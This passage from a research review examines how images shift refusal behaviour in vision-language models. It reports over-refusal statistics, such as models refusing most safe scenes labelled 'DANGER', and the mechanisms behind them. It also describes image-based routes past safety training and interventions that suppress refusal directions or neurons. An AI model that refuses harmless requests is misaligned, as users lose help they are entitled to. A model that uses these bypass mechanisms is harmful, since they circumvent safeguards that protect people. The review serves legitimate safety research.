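However, red worked this well only when the prompt mentioned it. When the prompt told the model to focus on any circle, the refusal rate was 46.3% with red circles, not much higher than the 41.8% with white ones. A prime shouldn't need the prompt to draw attention to it. The model may have treated the red circles and the matching words together as a warning from the user. When the prompt told it to look for red circles but the image contained only white ones, it refused less often than with no circles at all, perhaps because the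 absence of red implied that the user hadn't flagged anything.

Red circles also raised the refusal rate to 53.7% when the prompt didn't mention circles. This could be priming, but it could equally be that the circles pointed to part of the image, since there is no white-circle comparison for that prompt. Colour mattered much less on the 60 new pairs of scenes, where the refusal rate was 85% with red circles and 80% with white ones.

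The commercial models responded in different ways. The next table compares their results on the MSSBench scenes without a marker and with a marker plus an instruction to focus on it.

| Model | Refusal (%) | Correct hazard (%) | False refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.2 → 74.6 | 44.8 → 70.1 | 10.4 → 17.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2 → 83.6 | 47.8 → 76.1 | 14.9 → 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9 → 61.2 | 9.0 → 10.4 | 20.9 → 49.3 |

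The marker mostly helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash find the hazard. The rates at which they identified the hazard correctly rose at least as much as their refusal rates, with few or no extra false refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often, but rarely for the right reason.

The instruction to focus on the marker, rather than the marker itself, seems to have caused Claude's false alarms. With the same marker on the same picture but no such instruction, Claude's refusal rate stayed at 26.9%, its correct hazard rate rose to 20.9%, and its false refusal rate fell to 13.4%.

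### Cues that make models less cautious

*SAVeS* contains little evidence for the image-priming hypothesis that pictures can lead to unsafe compliance. Hinojosa and colleagues describe white circles as hiding hazards. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B refused to run a microwave with a knife inside when the circle was red, but went ahead when it was white. Across the MSSBench scenes, though, the model refused less often with white circles than with red ones, but more often than with no circles.

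The researchers also added printed labels to the pictures in their own scenes. The word "SAFE" lowered the refusal rate in dangerous scenes from 65.0% to 58.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 86.7% to 85.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B, a difference of four scenes and one scene respectively. The word "DANGER" had a far larger effect in the other direction, raising the larger model's false refusal rate in safe scenes from 23.3% to 91.7%.

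Refusing in nearly all of the safe scenes is clearly excessive, although some caution is reasonable in response to a danger label. An automated adversarial version of the experiment also produced false refusals in more than 80% of safe scenes in every reported setting.

By late 2025, the strongest models were already good at recognising hazards in these clearer pictures. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash identified the correct hazard in at least 95% of the dangerous scenes without any marker. But they also had false refusal rates of 50% and 57%, respectively, in the safe scenes. Some of these false refusals may have been only unnecessary warnings, but in this set, false alarms had become a bigger problem for these models than missed dangers.

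### Alarming pictures and harmless requests

Palaskar and colleagues found the same tendency towards caution in VLSU, where models often misclassified safe or borderline pairs when any part was unsafe. They also measured how often two older models refused requests under two instructions, one stressing harmlessness and the other helpfulness. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

| Model | Instruction | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
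|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Harmless | 34.7 | 62.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Helpful | 4.6 | 10.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Harmless | 12.9 | 23.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Helpful | 22.7 | 30.7 | 57.5 |

When instructed to be helpful, Gemini 1.5 refused 10.4% of borderline requests, down from 62.4%, but it also refused fewer unsafe requests, 53.9% instead of 90.8%. The pictures and requests were the same under both instructions, so the instruction seems to have changed the refusal threshold.

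Qwen2.5-VL-32B, by contrast, refused more safe requests and fewer unsafe ones when told to be helpful. A simple change in its refusal threshold would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the model had become worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

Qwen3-VL, a newer Qwen model, is also sensitive to instructions. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), adding a safety instruction raised its refusal rate on VLSU's harmless questions to as much as 43.7%.

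These results don't isolate the effect of an alarming picture, because the words also differ from one pair to the next. When Li and colleagues kept the harmless question the same and changed only the picture, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time with a harmful picture. The tenth, Qwen3-VL-2B, refused 42% of the time. Pictures of harmful text led to more refusals, with rates between 10% and 60%.

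*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) studied this second kind of picture in more detail by asking 18 models to "Describe the image" when the image showed a harmful request in writing. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 70.3%, compared with 13.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.8% for GPT-5. When the written request was harmless, every model except Llama 4 Scout refused less than 2% of the time.

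Ren and colleagues wanted models to describe such an image and warn about its content without repeating the dangerous part. Even the best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this only 12.9% of the time. That standard is debatable, since copying out a harmful question is much less dangerous than answering it. GPT-5 simply described 97% of the images, which many users would consider the right response.

The scoring can count an ideal answer as a refusal, so the refusal rates also need careful interpretation. The human baseline scored 100% on both refusals and ideal answers. GPT-5-Nano refused in 14.5% of its responses, and many of those refusals were therefore probably ideal answers. GPT-4.1 gave ideal answers only 0.2% of the time, so nearly all its refusals were unhelpful.

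Some of those refusals may have come from confusion about what the user was asking. In one case, GPT-4.1 followed the instruction written in a harmless image instead of describing the image. If it did the same with the harmful images, it was refusing a request that the user hadn't made. The image would then have caused a serious misreading, but by replacing the request rather than priming a different meaning of its words.

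## What changes inside the model when an image is added?

Adding an image to a harmful request can shift a VLM's internal state closer to the one a harmless request produces, even though the mechanism for refusing still works. Several research groups have measured such shifts, mostly in small open models, but they disagree about the direction. None has shown that the shift happens because the image changed the meaning of an ambiguous word.

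### From the picture to the first word of the answer

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a handgun and asks "What's the quickest way to put him down?" The encoder and projection layer turn the photograph into patch vectors. At this point, the vectors for "put him down" are the same as they would be if the photograph showed a cot.

That changes inside the language model, which processes the sequence through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every position in the sequence, whether it holds a patch or a piece of a word, has its own vector, called its activation or state. Each layer updates these states through attention, which moves information from one position to another. Leaving out some details,

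new hᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where hᵢ is the state at position i, vⱼ is the information that comes from position j, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives it. In a typical VLM, a position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. If the photograph comes before the question, the word "down" can take in information from the patches that show the gun, but those patches can't take in anything from "down". Words can change how a model represents a picture if they come first. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which text placed before an image did this and modestly improved performance on three visual tasks.

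The model predicts the first word of its answer from the state at the last position of the input, so anything that makes it start with "I can't help" instead of a helpful reply has to reach that position.

If the image changes how the model reads "put him down", the change would appear first at the positions of those words, as they take in information from the picture, and then pass to the last position. A change in the refusal threshold could leave the states at those words unchanged and instead alter how strong the signs of harm at the last position must be before the model starts to refuse. Most studies of refusal record only the last position, where the two changes can look the same.

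### The refusal direction

To find out how a model represents refusal, researchers record the last-position state for requests that the model refused and for requests that it accepted. The *refusal direction* d is the difference between the two averages:

d = μ(refused) − μ(accepted)

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose two refused requests have the states (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two accepted requests have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1), and their difference is d = (4, 3). Dividing d by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6).

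A state's score along this direction is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The average refused request scores 6.4 and the average accepted request scores 1.4. Suppose the model refuses everything above the midpoint, 3.9. A harmful request at (4, 2) scores 4.4, so the model refuses it. If a picture moves the state to (3, 1.5), the score falls to 3.3 and the model answers. If the picture moves the state to (1, 6) instead, the score is still 4.4 and the model still refuses, although the state has moved more than four times as far. A large shift inside the model may therefore have no effect on safety.

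The score may have fallen from 4.4 to 3.3 because the picture changed how the model interpreted this particular request. Alternatively, pictures may lower every score by 1.1, regardless of what they show or what the user asks. That would have the same effect as raising the threshold from 3.9 to 5.0.

A difference between averages shows only that the direction correlates with refusal. A stronger test is to change the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. D'Incà and colleagues report that earlier work on text-only models did this and found that suppressing the refusal direction removes refusals.

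### Harmful requests that look harmless

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) proposed that images push a model's states away from those its language model learned to handle safely. They used 1,110 harmful requests that the model could answer without the accompanying harmless picture. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers when they changed or removed the picture.

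| Model | Original picture | Blank picture | Picture with noise | Caption instead | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

A blank picture did about as much damage as a real one, so priming can't explain most of this effect. When the researchers plotted the last-position states in two dimensions, inputs with any kind of picture clustered separately from text-only inputs. This separation fits their proposal, but the plot alone doesn't show that it matters for refusal.

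To test whether it does, they partly reversed the shift:

corrected state = h(picture) + α[h(text only) − h(meaningless picture)]

where α sets the strength of the correction. Calculating the term in brackets separately for each request reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%. Using one common correction for the whole dataset reduced them to 5.4%.

This shows that changing the state can restore refusal, but it doesn't show that the correction removed only the effect of having an image. The model refuses nearly all of these requests as text, so adding h(text only) also adds the model's tendency to refuse them. The common correction may also partly add a tendency to refuse, because it came from a dataset in which every request was harmful.

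Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, examined the direction of this shift. Using LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, they compared requests accompanied by a related image with the same requests accompanied by a caption instead. A simple classifier trained on the models' states distinguished safe from unsafe text inputs with about 90% accuracy. On inputs with images, it labelled about 95% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

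When the model answered an unsafe request, the shift caused by the image pointed in much the same direction as the difference between unsafe and safe text, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). When it refused, the similarity was below 0.2. If adding an image always had the same effect, the similarity wouldn't differ in this way, so the particular image or request must matter as well.

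Blank images also shifted states towards the safe side, and Zou and colleagues concluded that the shift comes more from the presence of an image than from what it shows. Their comparison of images with captions can't fully support that, because a caption of a bomb contains the word "bomb", whereas the model has to recognise the bomb in a picture. If a small model recognises the bomb poorly, its state will look safer than with the caption because the model has less information about the danger.

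Their correction removed only the part of the shift that pointed towards safety. On MM-SafetyBench, which moves a key phrase of each request into an image, it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 69% to 40% when the image showed the phrase as printed text. When the image was a generated picture, the rate fell from 45% to 38%. The rate with text alone was 49%, so the generated pictures hadn't increased harmful answers, and the correction did more than undo damage from images.

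### Is the refusal mechanism still there?

Images do not completely disable the refusal mechanism. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues calculated the refusal direction from text alone, then took harmless requests with images and pushed the model's internal states along that direction until the model refused. They used the median push needed across 20 such requests to estimate the refusal boundary, the point where the model switches from answering to refusing.

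They then applied a push of that size to 50 other harmless image requests per model. The four open models refused between 68% and 92% of them. Pushes of the same size in the opposite direction or an unrelated one produced refusals at most 18% of the time. Only the direction differed, which is good evidence that it caused the refusals. A mechanism that the models use to refuse text requests can evidently make them refuse requests with images too.

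The next question was where harmful requests fall. The table shows the percentage that lay beyond the boundary.

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 91.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 89.0 | 51.9 |

These figures roughly follow each model's refusal rates for the two kinds of request, which suggests that the boundary reflects actual refusal behavior. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism is intact but that harmful requests with images fail to reach it.

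The paper sometimes describes the boundary as derived from text, but it was measured separately for text and for images because the push needed to cause a refusal differed. The direction therefore carries over from text to images, but the distance along it to the boundary doesn't. Adding an image could change the threshold for refusal as well as how harmful the request appears.

They also trained the models to close the gap. For each request, the training calculated a signed distance from the boundary,

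δ = (h − μ) · d̂ − τ

where μ is the average state for harmless image requests, d̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and τ is the push needed to cause refusal. A harmful request with a negative δ falls short of the boundary. The training penalised this, and also penalised moving harmful requests far past the boundary or changing the states of harmless ones.

This calibration used 200 pairs of text and image requests and raised the average refusal rate on 772 new harmful image requests from 38% to over 99%. Scores on MMBench, a test of ordinary visual questions, fell by about 1%. In the same comparison, four methods that adjust the model's states while it is running, including one from Liu, Shang and colleagues and one from Zou and colleagues, reduced MMBench scores by between 21% and 32%.

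The calibration shows that moving harmful requests across the boundary is enough to make the models refuse them, but not why the requests were on the wrong side. Most of the harmful content in these requests is in the image, so the models may have recognised it poorly or failed to connect it with the words. Ordinary visual questions are also a weak test of over-refusal, because few resemble harmful requests. Harmless questions about weapons or drugs would be a better test.

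### The part that all images share

D'Incà and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. When they gave Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 safe and unsafe pictures to describe, the models' states leaned towards refusal whatever the picture showed, so the text refusal direction hardly separated safe pictures from unsafe ones.

They suspected that all images share a component that happens to point towards refusal. To estimate it, they averaged the states produced by plain pictures in random colours, then subtracted this average from the state for each real picture. After the subtraction, the states for unsafe pictures aligned with those for refused text, and the states for safe pictures aligned with those for accepted text. Averaging eight coloured pictures worked almost as well as averaging 128.

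Their method, MARS, then strengthens whatever refusal signal remains. The table shows the percentages of unsafe and safe pictures that each of five models refused to describe, with the unsafe figure first.

| Model | Unchanged | Strengthened without subtraction | Strengthened after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 / 0.1 | 26.4 / 4.0 | 43.3 / 1.3 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 97.1 / 99.2 | 68.1 / 7.3 |
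| InternVL3.5 | 11.2 / 0.5 | 72.8 / 63.9 | 70.4 / 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 14.8 | 78.5 / 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 / 0.1 | 66.4 / 5.3 | 51.1 / 0.6 |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused almost everything, because the method strengthened a component that safe and unsafe pictures shared. The Qwen models still refused far more unsafe pictures than safe ones. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's score on a test of college-level visual questions from 50.8% to 38.2%.

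The shared component can't be priming, since plain coloured pictures produce it too. The change that remains after subtracting it does depend on the picture's content. In these experiments, alarming content moved the models towards refusal rather than unsafe compliance, although a request to describe a picture leaves little room for a misleading reading.

### Do the findings conflict?

The three studies that located image inputs along a line from acceptance to refusal used different models, tasks and starting points for their measurements.

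| Study | Models | Task | Image states measured against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | Requests with related images | A boundary between safe and unsafe text | Most look safe |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision | Requests with key content in the image | A refusal boundary for image requests | Many harmful ones fall short |
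| D'Incà and colleagues | Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 | Describing pictures | The text refusal direction | All lean towards refusal |

The results of Zhang, Li and colleagues can be true alongside those of D'Incà and colleagues. In the two-number example, harmless text scored 1.4 and the model refused text above 3.9. Suppose harmless image requests score 5, harmful ones score 6, and the model refuses image requests only above 8. All the image requests are then shifted towards refusal compared with harmless text, but the harmful ones don't score high enough to be refused. This explanation works only if the model needs a higher score to refuse an image request than a text request.

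D'Incà and colleagues also used the other paper's main dataset, MM-SafetyBench. After the subtraction, strengthening the text refusal signal raised refusals in all five models, for example from 46% to 85% in Qwen3-VL. Harmful image requests seem to carry a refusal signal too weak to make the model refuse, which is close to what Zhang, Li and colleagues found.

The conflict with Zou and colleagues is harder to resolve, because most image inputs fell on the safe side of their text boundary. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different models. A blank picture greatly increased unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5, but when Li and colleagues attached one to openly harmful requests, refusal rates in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B changed by less than 2 points. The shared component may well differ between older and newer models.

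Part of the lean towards refusal could also come from how D'Incà and colleagues measured it. They used the cosine similarity between the raw state and the refusal direction, which depends on where zero lies. In the two-number example, the average accepted request, (1, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the refusal direction even though the model accepts it. The models they tested also refused at most 0.5% of safe pictures before any intervention.

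### Where the signs of danger go

Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons (single numbers inside the model's layers) that cause refusal. They replaced a neuron's value on harmful requests with its average value on harmless ones. If this made the model less likely to refuse than changing randomly chosen neurons did, they counted the neuron as a safety neuron.

A search using harmful text found between 48 and 130 safety neurons in each of ten VLMs. The same search found between 0 and 9 when it used harmful pictures with a neutral instruction to explain the activity shown.

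Ablating the text neurons, here by fixing them at their average values on harmless inputs, reduced refusals of openly harmful requests by an average of 43 points. Ablating the visual neurons changed refusals by less than 1 point on average. When the instruction was neutral and only the picture showed any danger, ablating the text neurons still reduced refusals by 20 points on average, while ablating the visual neurons had effects ranging from a 7-point fall to a 24-point rise.

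Signs of danger in a picture therefore seem to affect refusal partly through neurons that also handle dangerous text. This fits the evidence that one refusal direction works for both pictures and text. It also means a picture could affect refusal by changing how the model interprets the words, although the experiment doesn't show this.

Some of the neurons may control how the model phrases a refusal rather than whether it refuses. Li and colleagues compared a judge's assessment of the answers with a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". In some models, ablating the neurons removed many more stock phrases than actual refusals.

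Models may have a visual safety mechanism even though the search found few visual neurons, because a search for individual neurons would miss a mechanism spread thinly over many. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing 50 directions that separated harmful from safe pictures reduced refusals by 53 points, compared with 25 points for random directions. The count of zero for GLM-4.1V is uninformative because that model refused only about 6% of the pictures in the search, which left few refusals to trace.

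The claim that text safety occupies only about five directions is less well supported. Removing five text directions from Qwen2.5-VL reduced refusals by 5 points, and removing 100 reduced them by 7. Ablating its text neurons had a far larger effect on openly harmful requests, so most of the mechanism probably lies outside those directions.

### Changing the decision without hiding the picture

A model can process a picture successfully and still decline to answer. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three VLMs harmless questions about pictures, once normally and once with an instruction not to answer if unsure. Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question without that instruction but declined 28% to 56% of them with it, depending on the question set.

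To test whether the model was still using the picture, researchers corrupted it and measured how much less likely the first word of the answer became. The word became less likely even when the model declined to answer. But that word might be "Sorry", so this shows that the decision to decline depended on the picture, not that the model still had the right answer available.

Their intervention is more informative. They calculated a direction that separates declined from answered questions and weakened it while the model was running. The table shows how Qwen3-VL-8B's answers changed, in percent.

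| Questions | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 (everyday pictures) | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| GQA (relations between objects) | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |

On VQA-v2, most of the recovered answers were correct, so the model had often declined questions it could answer. On the other two sets, wrong answers rose by more than correct ones, so much of the caution there was justified, and the title's claim that safety overrides vision is too strong for those questions.

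Interventions in later layers changed behaviour much more than those in early layers. This roughly fits a change in threshold, where the model processes the picture first and the cautious instruction affects the decision later. But declining because the answer is uncertain may work differently from refusing because it is harmful, and here an instruction, rather than an image, caused the change.

### Following a picture into the words

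The image-priming hypothesis requires that the picture affect how the model processes the words. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*. They studied whether VLMs give advice that is safe for a particular user, such as someone with a medical condition the model doesn't know about. Across eight models, the picture's emotional tone affected the safety of the answers more than the text's tone did. Answers were safer with negative pictures, while positive pictures seemed to weaken the models' response to worrying language.

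The researchers then traced this effect in two sizes of Gemma 3, using 2,000 pairs of inputs with identical text and different pictures. For each pair, they ran the model on both inputs and copied information from one run into the other just before that information reached the last position. Copying information from the text positions reproduced much more of the change in the model's response than copying it from the image positions.

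Only the pictures differed, so the text positions must already have picked up the relevant information from them. A further test showed that this happened in early layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a correction applied only in later layers is unlikely to remove the picture's influence cleanly.

Priming would take this route, but the experiment doesn't show that any word's meaning changed. A gloomy picture might instead make the model more cautious about everything, with the text positions only passing that caution along to the end of the input. The text positions also include the markers that separate the user's message from the answer, and models may use these markers for other processing.

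Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, found signs that models that can both answer questions and generate images internally represent an object a question describes but doesn't name. They took the model's internal state at one position in the text, inserted it into a request for a picture, and looked at the result. When the question asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on, the state at the word "animal" produced a picture of an elephant. In three of the five models they tested this way, states taken from markers after the question also often produced the unnamed object.

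Their method can show which meaning a model has given to an ambiguous word. They wrote sentences that used the same word in two senses, such as a whiskered seal and a red wax seal, and drew a picture from the model's state at each occurrence. The pictures showed both meanings correctly for 75% of the 20 words in three models (38% by chance) and for 62.5% in the fourth (31% by chance). The state at an ambiguous word therefore often contains the meaning its context supports.

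That experiment used other words as context, not a picture. Older evidence suggests that pictures can help, but it is thin. *Universal Multimodal Representation for Language Understanding* (2023) tested an earlier kind of language model that looked up pictures to go with a sentence. In "apple watch keeps telling me the time", the pictures appeared to help connect "apple" with "watch" and "time". This is a single example, and it relies on attention weights, which show where information could have come from but not what effect it had.

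No published experiment appears to have connected these steps to refusal. Sun and colleagues traced a picture's influence into the text but didn't test ambiguous words. Braun and colleagues did identify the meaning of ambiguous words, though not in a test of safety. The studies of harmful requests measured refusal mainly at the last position. Measurements there might not distinguish a picture that made "put him down" sound like a question about bedtime from one that made the model more lenient.

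## Does refusal training on text carry over to images?

Refusal training on text partly carries over to images. Safety training on text alone can make a VLM much safer when a harmful request comes with an image, but researchers have tested this mainly on requests whose harm is visible in the image or clear from the text. When only the combination of image and text is harmful, the measured improvements have come from training that included images. Much safety training also makes models refuse harmless requests, and several studies barely tested for that.

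The abilities a model needs to carry refusal training over to images depend on the input. To refuse a photographed handwritten note asking how to poison someone, a model only has to treat written words in a picture like typed ones. If a user photographs a bottle of poison and asks how to use it, the model has to recognise a dangerous object. If a user photographs a rooftop and remarks that they have always wondered what falling feels like, the model has to work out what the photo and the remark mean together. It could learn to refuse the note without getting any better at handling the rooftop message.

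### Training on text alone

The best evidence for carry-over comes from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers instead of only towards refusals. The training minimised

loss = −0.5 × L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + L(change)

L(harmful answer) is large when the model assigns a low probability to a harmful answer, so the minus sign means that training makes such answers less likely. L(refusal) is small when the model is likely to refuse a harmful request, and L(change) measures how far its answers to harmless questions have moved from its original answers.

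They applied this to the language models in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, using only text and leaving the vision encoder and projection layer unchanged. They also trained versions on images for comparison. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier judged harmful, for two sets of harmful requests with images.

| Model and test set | Original | Text unlearning | Unlearning on printed requests | Refusal training on printed requests | Refusal training on varied images |
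|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, set A | 75.7 | 7.5 | 28.5 | 61.1 | 7.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, set B | 37.5 | 1.8 | 21.0 | 38.2 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6, set A | 54.9 | 2.1 | 26.8 | 53.3 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6, set B | 40.7 | 1.6 | 20.0 | 39.2 | 5.3 |

Text unlearning did best in every row and took about 2 hours instead of 14. That doesn't mean text is better training material than images, because the printed requests came from one small dataset in which every image was a picture of text, while the text data covered many kinds of harm. Refusal training on varied images came close to text unlearning, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms matters more than whether the data includes images.

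The test sets mix several ways of presenting harmful content, so their results can't show whether refusal training carried over better to printed words or to scenes. Some of the prompts were also suspicious without the picture, including a published example about how to plant the pictured objects on a plane without being caught.

It is also unclear how cautious the models became. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed (68.2% before and 68.5% after), but the researchers didn't test harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

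The success of unlearning is little help in explaining why the models originally gave harmful answers. Unlearning makes those answers less likely however the model interprets the request, so it might work even when a picture has caused the model to misinterpret the request.

### Refusals tied to particular words

Refusal training on images also seemed easy with VLGuard, a safety dataset that Zong and colleagues published in 2024. The dataset pairs unsafe requests with refusals and safe ones with ordinary answers. After training on it, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the dataset's unsafe test requests, down from 64%, and refused only 4.5% of the harmless ones.

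*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) showed that much of this success depended on how the questions began. More than 80% of the harmless training questions began with the same word, and another opening word appeared only in harmful ones. A model could therefore get many of the training examples right without considering what the user wanted.

Rewording test requests to begin with the opposite cue, while keeping their meaning, raised the trained model's refusals of harmless requests from 4.5% to 92% and its harmful answers to unsafe requests from 0.2% to about 25%. The original LLaVA-1.5 refused 0.4% of the harmless requests with either wording, and its harmful answers rose only from 64% to 74%, so the training had created most of this sensitivity.

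Even without any rewording, the trained model refused 69% of harmless questions from a different dataset, SPA-VL, up from 15% before training. Its 4.5% refusal rate on VLGuard's own questions was misleading because those questions resembled the training data.

Chen and colleagues recommend unlearning instead, because it doesn't train on refusals, which a model can learn to associate with surface cues. Their best version gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the unsafe requests and 5% after rewording, and its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.3% to 7.6%. But the method pushes the model's internal states for harmful inputs towards a random vector, and 94% of the responses to unsafe requests were irrelevant, so they gave no harmful help but also no warning to users who needed one.

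Text training can miss a concept in another way if the model also generates images. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They first taught Janus-Pro, an open model that generates both text and images, to draw feet in response to an obscure phrase. They then trained it on text to refuse requests for pictures of feet, including misspelled ones, and to accept other requests.

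The model refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words but only 24% of those that used the obscure phrase, although the figure varied a lot between training runs. It could still draw feet when the researchers made it start generating an image, so the refusal training had changed its response to familiar words without removing the ability.

Janus-Pro received words and produced a picture, which is a different problem from understanding an image. Aerni and colleagues didn't test whether Janus-Pro would refuse a question about a photograph of feet. It might have refused if the photograph activated the same concept as the ordinary word. The low refusal rate may also have had little to do with images, since refusal training on text can miss an unfamiliar synonym in a text-only model too.

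### Changing the wording beside the same picture

If refusal depends on words, changing the wording should affect it even when the picture and the user's purpose stay the same. Xiao and colleagues tested this with 300 generated pictures from MM-SafetyBench. They showed each picture to Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B twice, once with a request that stated the harmful purpose and once with a harmless-sounding request that referred only to the activity in the picture.

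They then plotted the models' internal states along two axes, one for refusal and one for other aspects of meaning. The two versions of each request were close together on the meaning axis but far apart on the refusal axis. This suggests that the models represented both versions as similar in meaning but only the explicit one as something to refuse. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two requests can score alike on one axis and still differ in meaning.

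The models' attention seemed to show the same pattern. In explicit requests, harmful words received 16% of the attention on text, while in failed image requests, the patches showing something harmful received 3% of the attention on the image. But these figures aren't really comparable, because an image usually has many more patches than a short request has words.

Like MARS and MMALIGNER, their remedy uses a refusal signal from text. Their direction, v₀, points from risky image requests the model had answered to harmful text it had refused. They added v₀ to the model's states while the model was running, at a layer where adding it raised refusals of risky requests much more than refusals of harmless ones.

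Next they trained the direction itself, keeping the model's weights fixed. Leaving out the weighting of the terms, the main part of the objective is

loss = average over risky requests of max(0, R(v₀) − R(v)) + average over harmless requests of D(v)

R(v) is how strongly the model leans towards refusing after adding the direction v, and D(v) is how much v changes the model's next-word probabilities. The first term penalises v if it causes less refusal of risky requests than v₀ did, and the second penalises v for changing answers to harmless questions. Two similar terms apply to the model's internal states. The training data were 300 risky examples from VLSBench, which pairs harmless wording with dangerous pictures, and 217 ordinary questions from MM-Vet, a test of general ability.

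The next table separates the kinds of carry-over. HoliSafe, another safety benchmark, has separate sets for dangerous pictures and for inputs whose parts are harmless alone but dangerous together. Each cell shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after adding the trained direction.

| Source of the harm | Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words printed in the image | Printed requests | 28.6 → 8.2 | 31.8 → 1.0 |
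| Dangerous picture | VLSBench | 34.1 → 1.5 | 69.4 → 3.0 |
| Dangerous picture | HoliSafe | 92.5 → 64.5 | 96.7 → 64.6 |
| Joint meaning | SIUO | 46.7 → 19.8 | 68.9 → 23.4 |
| Joint meaning | HoliSafe | 56.7 → 19.4 | 82.2 → 21.6 |

All three kinds of harm decreased, but the results for dangerous pictures vary widely. The training examples came from VLSBench, which probably helped. The HoliSafe figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a careful warning without one would count as unsafe.

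The improvement on joint meaning is more impressive, since none of the training examples came from SIUO or HoliSafe. But it isn't purely carry-over from text, because the researchers used image requests to calculate and train the direction.

The share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 34% to 61% in Gemma-3-12B, so the method did more than add blunt refusals. Qwen's scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by about 1% or less. Its MM-Vet score is less informative because the same 217 questions appeared in training.

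None of these tests measures refusals of harmless requests about alarming pictures. In one published example, a user asked how to communicate clearly under pressure and attached a picture of a woman pointing a gun at a man. The original model gave general advice and ignored the gun. With the trained direction, it refused because advice might make things worse. This refusal may be too cautious, since the user could be the man or someone trying to calm the woman down. It is the kind of mistake to expect if the model now treats the gun alone as a reason to refuse.

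### Why each picture needs two answers

The harmless examples in that training were ordinary questions from MM-Vet, so the objective would have done little to keep a model from learning to refuse whenever an image contained a gun. The obvious fix is to add training examples that pair the same image with a harmless request and a helpful answer.

Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) built the training data for *Compositional Unalignment* from 700 everyday photographs. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote two requests for each photograph, one harmless and one that became harmful only in combination with the picture. The harmless request came with a helpful answer and the other with a refusal, which gave 1,400 examples. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B to reproduce these responses.

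If every picture of a gun comes with a refusal and every other picture with a helpful answer, a model can predict all the refusals without using the requests. Pairing prevents this by showing each picture once with a refusal and once with a helpful answer. The chance of a refusal given the picture is then exactly one half, so a rule based only on the picture does no better than guessing, and training does not favour it.

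The results were good for such a small dataset. The table compares them with Pragma-VL, a much more complex method whose reinforcement learning stage alone used 20,000 examples. All figures are percentages, and the harmless requests come from VLGuard.

| Model | Training | Safe answers on SIUO | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 26.3 | 0.2 |
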